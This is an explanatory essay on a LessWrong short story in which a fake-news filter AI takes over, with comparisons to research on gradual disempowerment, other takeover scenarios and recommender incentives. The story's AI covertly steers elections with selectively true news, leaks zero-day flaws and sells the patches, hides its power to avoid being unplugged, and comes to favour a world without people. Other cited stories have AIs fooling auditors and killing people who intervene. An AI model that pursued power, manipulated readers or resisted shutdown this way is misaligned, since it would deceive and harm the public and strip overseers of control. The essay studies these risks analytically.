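# AI takeover through a news filter: a scenario and the evidence for each step

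## The story and the question it answered

"A plausible story about AI risk" is a short work of fiction in which an AI that removes fake news from Facebook gains control of what people read, then of elections, and finally of power plants and nuclear launch sites. DeLesley Hutchins posted it on 10 June 2022 on LessWrong, a forum with a long history of debate about the dangers of advanced AI. The byline and date appear in *AI Risk Concrete Stories*, the forum's index of narratives meant to make abstract risks tangible. The AI (the filter, for short) ranks, labels and removes posts, and does it well. Nobody at the company wishes anyone harm. The filter's rise requires no technology that would have seemed exotic in 2022, apart from the filter's own competence.

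Hutchins probably knows the engineering at first hand. Google Research has a profile of a machine-learning researcher named Delesley Hutchins, and ML Anthology, an index of papers in the field, lists two 2022 papers under the same name, "Memorizing Transformers" and "Block-Recurrent Transformers", both about language models that can handle long texts. The name is rare enough that a coincidence seems unlikely. This background would explain why the plot specifies details that most fiction would leave vague, such as a shared language model and a tool for checking code.

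The story's setting is close to real events. Fortune (2016) reported that critics blamed Facebook for spreading false information during that year's US presidential campaign, including a made-up story that the Pope had endorsed Donald Trump. They also complained that its "mostly algorithm-controlled" feed sealed users into filter bubbles, where people see mainly what suits the views they already hold. In 2018, news broke that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had used data from millions of Facebook accounts to try to influence how people voted. Hutchins's story begins by giving the critics what they asked for, a machine that succeeds in removing fake news.

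### Four terms

A ranking system, or recommender system, is software that decides which items a user sees and in what order. Facebook's news feed uses one. A user has far more posts available each day than anyone could read, so the software scores each candidate post and puts the highest-scoring ones at the top. The score usually depends on predictions of whether that particular user will click on the post, comment on it or share it. Two people with the same friends can therefore see quite different posts, and neither can easily tell what the other saw.

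An objective is the measurable quantity that engineers train or tell a system to raise or lower. During training, the system's output is compared with the objective, and its internal numbers, called weights, are adjusted slightly to improve the result. This is repeated a very large number of times. The adjustments don't take into account why the engineers chose the objective. If they want an informed public and choose "less fake news in circulation" as their measure, training rewards the system for reducing fake news, whether or not the public becomes better informed.

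Misalignment is a difference between what an AI system pursues and what its makers intended. Cold Takes' *Why Would AI “Aim” to Defeat Humanity?* describes how faulty grading can cause it: people who train an AI by trial and error are sometimes confused or misinformed, so they will sometimes penalise a true answer and reward one that fools them, which trains the system to deceive. The filter is misaligned for a simpler reason. It pursues exactly the quantity that Facebook gave it, and that quantity is a poor stand-in for what Facebook wanted.

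AI takeover means AI systems gaining control over humanity's future that people did not knowingly grant and cannot take back. Some versions of the worry involve something like a war. One argument, made on the blog Cold Takes, is that AI could defeat humanity without superhuman intelligence if it could copy itself until it outnumbered people. Hutchins's filter never fights anyone; people install it, pay for it and vote for the politician who makes it compulsory.

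### Where the story came from

LessWrong's *AI Risk*, another of the forum's indexes, dates Eliezer Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" to 5 June 2022, five days before the story. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that can do the full range of intellectual work people can. Yudkowsky had been warning about such systems for two decades. His essay is a numbered list of reasons to expect that one would kill everyone.

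One of the first claims on the list is that a sufficiently capable AI, given any reasonable channel to the outside world, would soon be able to do without human infrastructure. Yudkowsky illustrated this with nanotechnology, machines on the scale of molecules. In his scenario, the AI gets onto the internet and emails DNA sequences to firms that make proteins to order. It bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know the client is an AI to mix the proteins in a beaker. The mixture forms a microscopic factory, which builds better machines. These copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air, perhaps ride the jet stream around the planet, enter people's bloodstreams, and kill everyone within the same second when a timer runs out. Yudkowsky offered this as the least that a powerful enough system could do.

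One reader had questions about the essay but was reluctant to ask them, because they disliked conflict and feared that Yudkowsky or someone else would yell at them. That reader started the *AGI Safety FAQ / all-dumb-questions-allowed thread*, where people could ask any question about AGI safety, however basic, without researching it first. People who answered were not allowed to insult anyone.

An anonymous reader complained in the thread that arguments about AI risk seemed to come mixed with a certain kind of utilitarianism (the moral theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall) and with "a very particular transhumanist aesthetic about the future". Transhumanists hope that technology will carry people far beyond their present bodies and minds. The reader listed nanotechnology, spacecraft that copy themselves, shells around stars to capture their light,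 and simulated minds as parts of that future. The reader found these ideas unconvincing, or at least much less convincing than the people who talked about them seemed to, suspected that the case for worrying about AI could do without them, and asked whether there was a minimal version.

The thread produced several answers. One cited Ajeya Cotra's forecast of a 10% chance of transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052, and concluded that anyone under fifty might die of it. Another said that the argument requires only an AI that chooses actions by their expected results, and that the self-copying spacecraft don't matter because humanity would be doomed with or without them. These answers remove the science fiction but don't replace it with anything a sceptical reader could picture.

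Hutchins's reply grew too long for the thread and became a separate post. Its scenario involves neither DNA synthesis nor "grey goo", the self-copying nanomachines that consume the world in older accounts of AI takeover. The post drew little attention, with 16 points from readers' votes and two comments in the LessWrong index, compared with 908 points and 701 comments for "AGI Ruin". Later that day, the user avturchin posted another plausible scenario, in which an AI builds military infrastructure alongside people and then turns on them.

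Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on AI risk from outside the forum, found surprisingly little writing on how exactly a catastrophe would come about, as the anonymous reader had. Writers tended to point to self-replicating nanotechnology, an AI that rapidly improves itself, or an AI that can talk anyone into anything, and Nintil repeatedly wondered whether these would run into physical limits. Hutchins's story does without the nanotechnology. It keeps the self-improvement but makes it slower, since human researchers do the improving. The persuasion is almost mundane, because the filter chooses what people read over breakfast and never has to talk them into anything.

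The story is also closer to "AGI Ruin" than its different setting suggests. Yudkowsky included a system able to treat people as machinery to manipulate, with any two-way channel to them, among the kinds of AI too dangerous to get wrong even once. A news feed is such a channel, since it sends out posts and receives clicks. Yudkowsky also imagined using a language model on Twitter to improve public debate with scientifically literate arguments, and dismissed the idea as pleasant but far too weak to save the world from other AI projects. Hutchins's filter resembles that harmless-sounding system, yet in the story it takes over.

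### The plot

Facebook installs new AI software to filter posts. The filter needs some freedom of action to separate fact from fiction, so the company lets it reorder people's feeds, attach fact-checking links and ban some posts. It also crawls the internet to identify untrustworthy sites and keep up with events. For each user it keeps a feature vector, a list of numbers learned from data that encodes traits such as education, race and political preference. The official use of these profiles is to trace how fake news spreads through different groups, but they also make the filter very good at targeting advertisements, which earns Facebook a great deal of money.

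The filter's model of the world then comes to include the filter itself. Hutchins says that it becomes self-aware "in a sense", meaning only that among the trillions of numbers that track users, events and facts, a few now track the system itself. In the story, this is a predictable result of the software's design. Facebook built it to understand the news, follow world events, and measure how its own decisions about the feed correlate with the spread of fake news. Such a system would be expected to register that its decisions affect what people believe, share and buy.

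The filter now begins to influence its users. It makes the same kind of prediction as before, but more accurately, and it can now predict that arranging the feed in a certain way will nudge a particular person in a direction associated with less fake news. It then predicts that having more power would reduce fake news, so it starts to shift voters towards politicians who are friendly to Facebook. It also identifies users who work for the company and shows the relevant ones published research that would make it more capable. Posts critical of AI become less visible, papers on AI safety get few citations, and Facebook, richer than ever, buys more hardware.

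The public is delighted. Users come back to the site, the share price soars, and the company launches Face News, which collects articles, summarises and rewords them, and turns them into a personal newspaper with a style and subjects that suit each reader. Each copy carries a truthful guarantee that Facebook has checked the facts. Face News never prints a falsehood, and even experts are impressed. It soon starts to replace Fox News and its rivals among supporters of every party.

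An obscure, ignorant and amoral politician named Murpt, who is a keen reader of Face News, wins the next presidential primaries. Murpt seems to take speech material straight from the personal news feed, and it works very well. During the general election, the opposing candidate faces one small scandal after another. None leads to anything, but each goes viral and gets far more attention than it deserves, while unflattering stories about Murpt never spread. AI safety researchers suspect that Face News has skewed the race, but they can't prove it because every item was true.

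Soon after the election, a wave of cyberattacks cripples American infrastructure. Terrorists and Russia carry them out, but Murpt blames China. Each attack exploits a zero-day flaw, a software vulnerability that the maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed. Investigators find that someone anonymously described each flaw on an obscure social media site a few days or hours before the attack, as if sharing a curiosity. Hutchins never says who, but the reader is plainly meant to suspect the filter, which would have armed the attackers without attacking anything itself.

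Facebook sells a remedy called Fasecure, a security product that runs on the same large language model as Face News. Sharing one model across all products is cheaper, and the company now trains it continuously on program code as well as news. Fasecure scans its customers' code, watches the internet for reports of new flaws, and repairs vulnerabilities as it finds them. A second AI tool certifies that each repair is safe. Murpt reads about Fasecure in Face News and orders government agencies to install it, through executive orders of doubtful legality. Attacks on private companies continue at huge cost, but Fasecure always patches its customers' systems just in time. Soon everybody has it, and the attacks die down. The arrangement resembles a protection racket, though the customers never learn that they are paying into one.

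By the end the filter controls the flow of news, the internet, power plants, water supplies and nuclear launch facilities. It has killed no one. Nor will it, so long as the factories that supply its hardware and electricity need human workers. Most people have noticed nothing, and even the experts are not convinced that there is a problem. The story closes on three facts that the filter has lately been considering:

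1. If people discover how much power it has, they will unplug it.
2. If they unplug it, fake news will run rampant.
3. If there are no people, nobody will read fake news.

The first two lines give the filter a reason to stay hidden and to resist being switched off. The third does not depend on them. Let F be the amount of fake news that people consume. F is small while the filter runs, though some fake news always slips through, and large if the filter is unplugged. If there are no people, F is zero, its minimum. An objective that counts only F therefore ranks an empty world above even the best-informed society, whether or not anyone ever tries to unplug the filter. The filter's dependence on human labour holds it back, but that dependence could end.

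Much of the story is satire. Murpt is an anagram of Trump, and Hutchins adds in an aside that the story had promised to be plausible. A group of LessWrong readers, put at 0.000001% of the population, tries to escape to Antarctica and live as hunter-gatherers. They fail because they don't know how to hunt seals and because their orders for winter jackets keep vanishing in mysterious billing errors. The missing jackets are also part of the plot, since by then the filter can tamper with the billing software. The story closes in the style of a corporate memo, remarking that these are serious issues which someone will need to address. The argument doesn't depend on any of the jokes, and one of the first commenters pointed out that the story would work without Murpt. It does depend on the quality of the fact-checking, because somebody could have caught Face News if it had printed lies.

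### The plot as seven premises

Without the names and the jokes, the story asks its reader to accept seven claims:

1. **The filter learns to influence readers.** It starts by judging posts and comes to choose them for what they will do to the people who see them.
2. **It seeks power.** More users, more hardware and friendlier politicians all help to reduce fake news, so it works to get them.
3. **Selected true stories can move opinion.** Choosing what people see, with no false statement anywhere, is enough to decide an election.
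4. **One filter reaches most people.** A single system becomes the main source of news across party lines.
5. **Nobody can prove a bias.** Researchers suspect the filter and cannot establish it well enough to make anyone act.
6. **It gains control of infrastructure.** Governments and companies hand it the power to change the software that runs essential services.
7. **It then has reason to remove humans.** Its objective favours a world without readers, and it acts on that once it no longer needs workers.

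Hutchins supports some of these claims better than others. Hutchins argues for the claim about influence from what Facebook designed the filter to measure, but gives the claim about power only one sentence, in which the AI deduces it. The claims about true stories, market reach and proof concern voters, media companies and the quality of evidence, so they could be true or false regardless of what happens inside the software.

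The steps also support different conclusions. If a filter can influence its readers with true stories and reaches most of the public, whoever controls it can tilt an election, whether or not the software has goals of its own. If the filter does seek power and ends up running the infrastructure, the result is a takeover even if it never harms anyone, because people will have lost control that they did not knowingly give away and cannot recover. The killing at the end requires all the earlier steps, as well as factories that can run without people.

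## What makes a takeover gradual

A takeover is gradual if control passes to AI systems in many small steps. Slowness doesn't imply that a takeover is unnoticed, unplanned or harmless, though the word "gradual" tends to suggest all three. Conspirators can spend ten years secretly preparing a violent coup, and a country could hand its economy to machines within eighteen months, openly and without violence. So it helps to ask four separate questions about any takeover story: how fast control passes, whether the process is hidden, whether one agent plans it, and whether it involves force.

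Hutchins gives no dates, but the plot of "A plausible story about AI risk" includes a presidential primary, a general election and the spread of a new security product to almost every computer system in the country. These events would probably take at least two or three years. One early commenter imagined a slower version, in which individual states adopt the security product first and it becomes dominant in government over years, simply because it works. Both versions are much slower than the instant extinction in "AGI Ruin".

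The process is only partly hidden. Facebook announces each product, and the public buys it knowingly, but nobody sees that a single system is using all of the products to pursue one goal. No human shares that goal, and the system is the only planner, forming its plan as it goes along.

The takeover in the story is slow, hidden and planned by one agent, but it is not peaceful, because it relies on sabotage and the story's last lines hint at killing.

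Whether people could undo the takeover depends more on its secrecy than its speed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts a loss of human influence as an existential catastrophe only if people have lost the practical ability to shape important decisions and permanently lack any realistic means of getting it back. More automation is not enough. By this test, the takeover is unfinished when the story ends, because the filter expects people to unplug it if they find out. Until it can manage without people, it keeps its hold on them only while it stays secret.

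A takeover can also become irreversible in the open. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagined people delegating their work to something like 100 billion AI employees. People would then have no other way to get the work done, and the AI workforce could stop anyone who tried to go back. Christiano said that almost all the "people" doing anything in the world would be against going back.

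### One cause, working slowly

Much of the academic debate uses a distinction from *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024). Kasirzadeh uses "existential risk" to mean the possibility that humanity dies out or suffers a decline from which it can never recover. She describes two ways AI could bring this about.

Under the decisive hypothesis, the danger comes from abrupt, large-scale events caused by a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. The standard example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It gets rid of humans because they might switch it off and because their bodies contain useful material.

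Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions that would not be existential on their own build up and interact over time. They weaken society's ability to recover, until some triggering event causes a permanent collapse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a scenario set in 2040 called the "perfect storm MISTER". The acronym stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By then, deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents at once. Markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust any source of information, and regional conflicts grow into larger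 wars while governments are too busy at home to coordinate.

Hutchins's story resembles an accumulative catastrophe in that it takes years and involves manipulation, insecurity and cyberattacks on infrastructure. But Kasirzadeh separates the two hypotheses by their causes as well as their pace, and the causes in Hutchins's story are different. An accumulative catastrophe starts with many AI systems, each disturbing its own part of society, whereas Hutchins has only one. Accumulative harms travel along particular paths between sectors, but the filter ends up almost everywhere because all of Facebook's products share its model. The harms in the MISTER scenario also make society more fragile, until cyberattacks bring it down. In Hutchins's America, the cyberattacks create demand for a security product and then die down, while the news gets more accurate and life runs smoothly.

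The filter's rise is closer to Kasirzadeh's account of the decisive route, in which a superintelligence acquires computing resources, becomes more capable, and uses its new abilities to acquire more, while nothing effectively counters it. The filter repeats this cycle with users, money and hardware. Its rise lacks only the abruptness that the definition of the decisive hypothesis requires. Because it has a decisive cause but happens gradually, the story fits neither the decisive nor the accumulative definition completely.

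Kasirzadeh recommends central control of advanced AI to guard against decisive risks, on the model of nuclear non-proliferation. For accumulative risks, she recommends a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share their findings, as financial regulators do when they look for risks to the whole system. In Hutchins's story, a media regulator would find accurate news, an election regulator would find no false statements, and a cybersecurity agency would find that customers' losses had fallen. Somebody would have to compare all three findings to have any chance of spotting the one system behind them. Kasirzadeh proposes combining sector monitoring with central oversight, and the filter scenario is a good reason to have both.

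Kasirzadeh also answers two objections to the accumulative hypothesis. The first is that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity survived. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic supports only part of her reply, since it showed that a shock can reach the whole world but did not cause a global collapse. The second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms well enough for the idea to be useful. Kasirzadeh considers the complexity realistic and calls for simulations and early-warning measures, but acknowledges that researchers have yet to build and validate the models these would need.

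In Hutchins's story, Face News is accumulative in a narrower sense. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) applies the term to risks that arise from the repetition, ordering, persistence or feedback of a person's exchanges with AI. For example, a chatbot might answer someone in distress with replies that are each sympathetic, plausible and within the rules, but harmful as a series. Similarly, every Face News article is true, so any damage has to come from the sequence.

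### Losing influence without a plot

People could also lose control without a collapse or any AI wanting power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. The larger reason, it argues, is that these institutions cannot run without human labour and thought. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because people have always had it.

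If AI can do people's work better or more cheaply, institutions stop needing people, and people lose the influence that came from being needed. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70%, so Americans shape their economy through their work and their spending. Once machines do the work, people lose their wages and buy much less, unless governments redistribute income on an unprecedented scale.

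States would change for a similar reason. Political scientists use the term "rentier state" for a government funded by something like oil revenue instead of taxes on its citizens. Such a government can neglect its citizens without losing its income. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would be in much the same position. If machines also staffed its police and army, it would no longer face the risk of officers refusing an order.

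The argument about culture is less familiar. Harmful ideologies have always needed human followers, so those that ruined their followers tended to disappear with them, which roughly limited how destructive an ideology could become. That limit no longer holds if AI systems write, spread and partly consume the culture.

These institutions may not keep one another in check. Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments regulate companies, but companies also lobby governments. Fixing the problem in one place can also move it to another. Suppose the state taxes AI profits and uses the money to support everyone. Citizens then depend on the state for their income, and the state no longer needs their taxes.

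A gradual takeover can happen without any AI scheming. Companies and states adopt AI to keep up with their rivals, and individuals adopt it because it is useful or good company. In the milder outcome, people stay rich but no longer control the course of events. In the worse one, they struggle to afford food or land because AI-run businesses can outbid them for resources.

Both takeovers are slow, but unlike the one in Hutchins's story, the one that Kulveit and colleagues describe happens in public, has no planner and requires no violence. Dependence on human labour matters in both. Hutchins's filter spares people while it needs their labour, and according to Kulveit and colleagues the same dependence has kept whole societies roughly in line with human interests.

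*Who's in Charge?* (2026) provides some evidence about a smaller version of the problem. It examines real conversations with chatbots for "situational disempowerment", in which relying on an AI leaves someone with a distorted picture of reality or with value judgements that are not authentically their own. Deferring to an AI does not count on its own. The study describes the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues as a more permanent and structural form of the same thing. However, its evidence is about individuals and does little to show whether institutions would stop responding to people.

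### Would everyone lose power?

The AI researcher Tom Davidson raised the main objections in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He thought the convincing versions of the scenario either require misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power. He considered a future in which every human loses power, even though engineers have solved technical alignment, about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

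Davidson argued that even if human work becomes worthless, some people will still own capital and receive the income from it, and governments can tax whatever AI systems earn. People with money will also remain customers, who influence which culture succeeds. Davidson also found it hard to see how the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies could lose control. If alignment were solved, each of them could have a truthful AI adviser warning of what was coming, and the group would be small enough to make a deal.

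Kulveit replied that the owner on paper often doesn't have control in practice. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Kings once had a good deal of say in what its predecessors collected and could spend the money, but the king can no longer do either. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, gave a related example in an interview with Robert Wiblin. The English aristocracy owned the land, had political connections and could see the Industrial Revolution happening, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. The royal example is weaker than it looks, because English kings can hardly have failed to notice the threat to their power after Charles I was executed and James II was deposed.

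Kulveit's reply about culture is stronger. Davidson treats customer demand as a check on producers, but people get many of their wants from the culture around them, so whoever produces most of the culture also shapes that demand. Readers can leave Face News at any time, but their sense of what is worth reading comes partly from Face News. Davidson answered that people would still own and control the AI systems producing the culture. That is also true of Facebook in the story, but it doesn't help because Facebook has no idea what its system is doing. The filter is misaligned, though, so we can't infer from the story what would happen with AI that faithfully served its owners.

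Much of the dispute depends on what "aligned" means. Kulveit means an AI that does what its developer wants and approves of, and handles conflicts between those wants without doing anything egregiously bad. He believes disempowerment could happen even with such an AI, because one that served a government as an institution might leave no individual in charge. Davidson is much less worried about systems that meet this standard, and asks why government officials wouldn't notice the problem and change the AI's goals. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz sides with Kulveit in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He considers gradual disempowerment the baseline outcome even if AI is aligned to its users and developers, because people would voluntarily hand over more and more power.

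Davidson seems right that the paper does not explain in enough detail how the last few powerful people would lose power. This may be little comfort to everyone else, but rule by a handful of owners would be a human seizure of power, not an AI takeover.

He adds that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good, and that people can respond to a gradual problem as it emerges, with AI to help them. The slow pace helps only if people can see the problem, and in Hutchins's story nobody can establish that there is one.

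Gradual scenarios may also underestimate interruptions and resistance. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. It also discusses an account in which AI systems come to run society without people challenging them. A commenter similarly found Hutchins's story unlikely because the real world would contain more actors. Rival platforms, opposing parties and foreign governments would have reasons to obstruct the filter.

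### Damage that falls short of takeover

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) defends a weaker claim that requires no takeover. It uses the philosopher Toby Ord's idea of an existential risk factor, which is something that may not be an existential risk itself but makes an existential catastrophe more likely or people less able to respond to one. The usual example is a war between great powers, which could push them to develop or use nuclear or biological weapons.

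They argue that AI is already damaging the way people get information. Search engines and social media earn money from advertising, so their AI promotes whatever holds attention, which is often material that makes people angry. A polarised public elects politicians who refuse to compromise, so laws against serious dangers fail to pass. In a pandemic, people who believe conspiracy theories may refuse masks and vaccines. A public that cannot agree on the danger of climate change will not agree on a response. None of these effects requires an AI more capable than those of 2022.

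Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen explain how the harm could come about, but they present this as a hypothesis and don't estimate the added risk. They also deliberately leave out most of the ways AI might help people deal with the same dangers.

Hutchins's filter is an awkward case for this view because it removes the false information that the view is concerned with. Society still becomes worse at protecting itself, since warnings about AI never make the headlines. Some scholars whom Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite go further and regard information threats as an existential risk in their own right, ending in an Orwellian world where truth has lost its meaning. Hutchins's scenario instead reaches a loss of control through accurate news.

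### Four other takeover stories

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two scenarios. In the first, machine learning makes it much easier to pursue goals that people can measure than goals they cannot. An AI can learn by trial and error how to get Bob to vote for Alice, but not how to help Bob work out whether he should. Police forces reduce complaints and raise the public's sense of security, eventually by hiding their failures. Companies raise profits, eventually by manipulating their customers. Many people sense that something has gone wrong, but they are also getting richer, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone badly wrong. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper". The filter's objective would fit among his examples.

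In the second part, training produces some systems that seek influence for its own sake. They score well because performing well helps them gain influence, and for years they make themselves useful and look harmless. Then a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack causes some automated systems to fail, the failures spread, and people cannot recover. Christiano also allows for a bloodless version, in which military leaders issue an order and the automated forces ignore it.

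For most of his *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), nothing is kept secret. AI runs factories, investment funds and weapons procurement, and people gradually lose the ability to judge its work except by results. When an AI cheats, they improve the measurements by auditing the auditors and adding cameras to check the existing ones. This works for a long time. Eventually, only other AI systems can tell whether a factory is making widgets or weapons, and those systems have learned to ensure that nobody ever reports a problem. Finally, the AI systems seize the sensors and data centres, replace the training data with "images of optimal news forever", and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

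Christiano's story ends much like Hutchins's, because in both a perfect score no longer requires a world that is good for people. Christiano centred the story on a transition of about three years, which felt a bit fast to him, and guessed at a range of 3 to 30 years. He did not offer it as his main forecast. In the story, alignment is harder, society is more competent, and the outcome is worse than he expected.

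"A Friendly Face", written at a research programme called AI Safety Camp, is the closest of the four to Hutchins's plot. In 2026 a company called MegaAI releases Friendlyface, a personal assistant that gives excellent advice and, among other things, screens out fake news. The safety team had four extra weeks to prove that it was deceptive, but failed. Rival companies lose data in strange ways, and their best staff move to MegaAI. A year after the launch, the directors only carry out their assistants' suggestions, and highly automated factories are being built for no purpose anyone can explain. Friendlyface has some of its opponents fired or jailed and others killed in staged accidents, and nobody ever discovers its goal.

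The physicist Max Tegmark opens his book *Life 3.0* (2017) with a version in which humans plan the takeover. The Omega Team, a secretive group inside a technology company, builds an AI called Prometheus and keeps it confined. Prometheus earns them a fortune, first from online piecework and then from films and series. They use the money to build a media empire, whose news channels first win viewers' trust and then shift their political views, until the team effectively runs the world.

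| Story | Pace | Hidden? | Who plans it? | Force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A plausible story about AI risk" | A few years | Products public, purpose secret | One AI | Sabotage; killing hinted at |
| *What failure looks like*, part one | Slow, with no clear turning point | No, but hard to interpret | Nobody | Not as the main cause |
| *What failure looks like*, part two | Slow, then usually sudden | Yes, the systems look harmless | Many AI systems, with no shared plan needed | Usually, though a bloodless version exists |
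| *Another (outer) alignment failure story* | About three years | Open but incomprehensible, until the last step | No single AI | At the end |
| "A Friendly Face" | About a year after launch | Yes | One AI | Yes |
| *Life 3.0*, prelude | A few years | Yes | People using an AI | Mostly persuasion |

The Omega Team and Hutchins's filter use much the same method, a trusted news service that slowly shifts its audience's views. A viewer could not tell whether the programmes served the machine's purpose or its owners'. Evidence that a news service had tilted an election would therefore not establish whether an AI was taking over or people were conspiring with the help of very capable software.

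### A filter on the reader's side

Propaganda plays little part in Christiano's 2021 story, which puzzled Wei Dai, a computer scientist and longtime LessWrong contributor. Dai asked how people in that world would avoid manipulation by other people's AI systems without cutting themselves off from everyone they didn't trust. Christiano answered, in part, that automated systems would read most messages before he did and tell him what effect the messages were meant to have. Like Hutchins's filter, these systems would influence what reached a person, but they would work for the reader.

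Christiano expected this to work because a defender whose model of the reader is as good as the manipulator's can make the same predictions. Suppose a manipulator picks message Y because Paul is likely to do X after reading it, for some reason Paul would not endorse. The defender can predict this too, and can block the message or attach a warning. Senders might also have to put down a deposit or accept legal liability, so that even a failed attack would cost them something.

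Dai thought the hardest attack to stop would look like a normal conversation about philosophy or ethics, kept up for as long as necessary, with no error that the target or the target's AI could detect. A filter might respond by predicting what a friend would naturally say and treating anything unusual as a sign that someone had manipulated the friend. But it would then also flag friends who had simply changed their minds. The friend's own AI would start warning them that an unexpected opinion could get them blocked, and people's moral thinking would gradually follow whatever the filters predicted. A purely defensive filter could thus take over a society's thinking without anyone having planned it.

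Christiano preferred to judge the effects of a message instead of guessing whether the sender had been compromised. In his simple case, J is the judgement a person would reach after ideal reflection, J′ is the one they actually reach, and J″ is their AI's estimate of J after it has seen J′. An attacker sends a message to distort J′, hoping to distort J″ as well. If the AI knows everything the attacker knows, the attacker cannot push J″ in a predictable direction, because the AI would have predicted the same push and allowed for it. This is harder to apply in practice, because nobody has a definition of ideal reflection and the attacker may know things about other people that the defender does not.

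He then considered an attack that closely resembles Face News. The attacker thinks of several things an honest person might say, and sends only the one that moves Paul furthest towards a chosen conclusion. Repeated often enough, this could badly mislead him. The defender can tell which way each message pushes, and should notice after a few that they all push the same way. But it never sees the messages the attacker discarded, so it may be unable to distinguish manipulation from a run of good evidence.

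Christiano thought that defending against manipulation, like computer security, did not seem especially hard in principle but might prove too hard for civilisation to manage. His defence requires a second system that is about as capable as the attacker's and loyal to the reader, which nobody in Hutchins's story has. Face News selects the articles, and the only AI that checks them is the filter itself.

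## How a filter could learn to change its readers

In "A plausible story about AI risk", more accurate predictions are enough for the filter to begin steering its readers, without a new goal. If this is right, a company that kept improving its ranking system would eventually get one that influences people, whether or not anyone had asked for that.

The story's claim depends on which results count during training, as well as on how well the filter can predict them. A filter might predict that a month of articles about medical research would leave a certain reader less likely to fall for miracle cures. But if its training counts only what the reader shares today, that prediction has no effect on what it chooses to show.

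### Today's feed and tomorrow's readers

Suppose the filter chooses a feed every day. Let aₜ be the feed on day t, and let dₜ stand for the readers' dispositions that day: what they believe, what interests them, how readily they pass on a rumour. The number of false stories they share, Fₜ, depends on both:

Fₜ = f(aₜ, dₜ)

The feed also affects what the readers will be like the next day:

dₜ₊₁ = g(dₜ, aₜ)

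Facebook wants few false stories over the long run, so it trains the filter to make this sum as small as possible, on average:

J = F₀ + γF₁ + γ²F₂ + γ³F₃ + …

The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, sets how much later days count. At γ = 0.5, a false story shared tomorrow counts half as much as one shared today. At γ = 0.999, the two count almost equally.

A feed can lower J by leaving out false stories, which reduces today's count. It can also lower J by changing the readers, so that they share fewer false stories tomorrow and afterwards. If γ is zero, J is simply F₀, and the readers' dispositions d₀ are already fixed when the filter makes its choice. Changing readers then earns nothing. Researchers call a system myopic if its training counts only the immediate result of each action. If γ is above zero, a small change in today's feed has this effect on J:

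(change in F₀) + γ × (change in tomorrow's readers) × (effect of that change on F₁) + similar terms for later days

Training with a long horizon therefore rewards the filter for changing its readers whenever the later gain is larger than the immediate loss. Hutchins is right that the formula contains no desire for influence, but two filters that predicted their readers equally well would behave differently if one had γ = 0 and the other γ = 0.999.

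Good and bad changes in readers can have the same effect on this sum. Readers share fewer hoaxes if they learn to check sources, but also if they lose all interest in politics or stop trusting any outlet except Facebook. If F counts only what happens on Facebook, the filter could also improve its score by irritating the most gullible users until they left.

The filter in the scenario is probably not myopic. Its job is to reduce the spread of fake news, and a false story can take days to spread, so any sensible measure of its performance has to include results that come well after each decision.

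### When a short-sighted system looks ahead

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that setting γ to zero does not reliably solve the problem. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's inputs caused by its own outputs. A news recommender's inputs are its users, so it can cause such a shift by driving some people away or by changing the interests of those who stay. The shift is sometimes welcome, as when a good collision alarm makes drivers brake and so encounters fewer collisions.

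Krueger and colleagues say an incentive for a behaviour is present if that behaviour would improve the system's score. The incentive is revealed if the training method would teach the behaviour, more often than chance, to a learner with enough capacity and experience. It is pursued if the learner behaves that way. In these terms, a myopic recommender may have an incentive to change its users, since some users are easier to predict than others, but its training does not reveal the incentive. Engineers who don't know this may reveal it by changing something that seems unrelated.

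To see which training methods do so, they built two "unit tests", environments simple enough that a learner should pursue any incentive its training reveals. In the prediction test, the learner repeatedly guesses two random numbers that each average zero, and its penalty is the squared error. Within a round, zero is the best guess for both. But whenever the learner guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round, which makes it easier to guess. Guessing that high adds at least 0.25 to the expected penalty now and reduces it later. A learner fails the test if it learns to do this.

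The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always gains half a point in the current round and loses a full point in the next. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 points per round, while one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set the discount factor γ to zero, so a myopic agent should defect every time. An agent that cooperates is giving up points now for the sake of later rounds.

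Learners trained in the ordinary way almost always passed the test. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a tuning method that trains many copies of a learner in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. The scoring rule was unchanged, but the learners now often failed, especially with large populations and short intervals between replacements.

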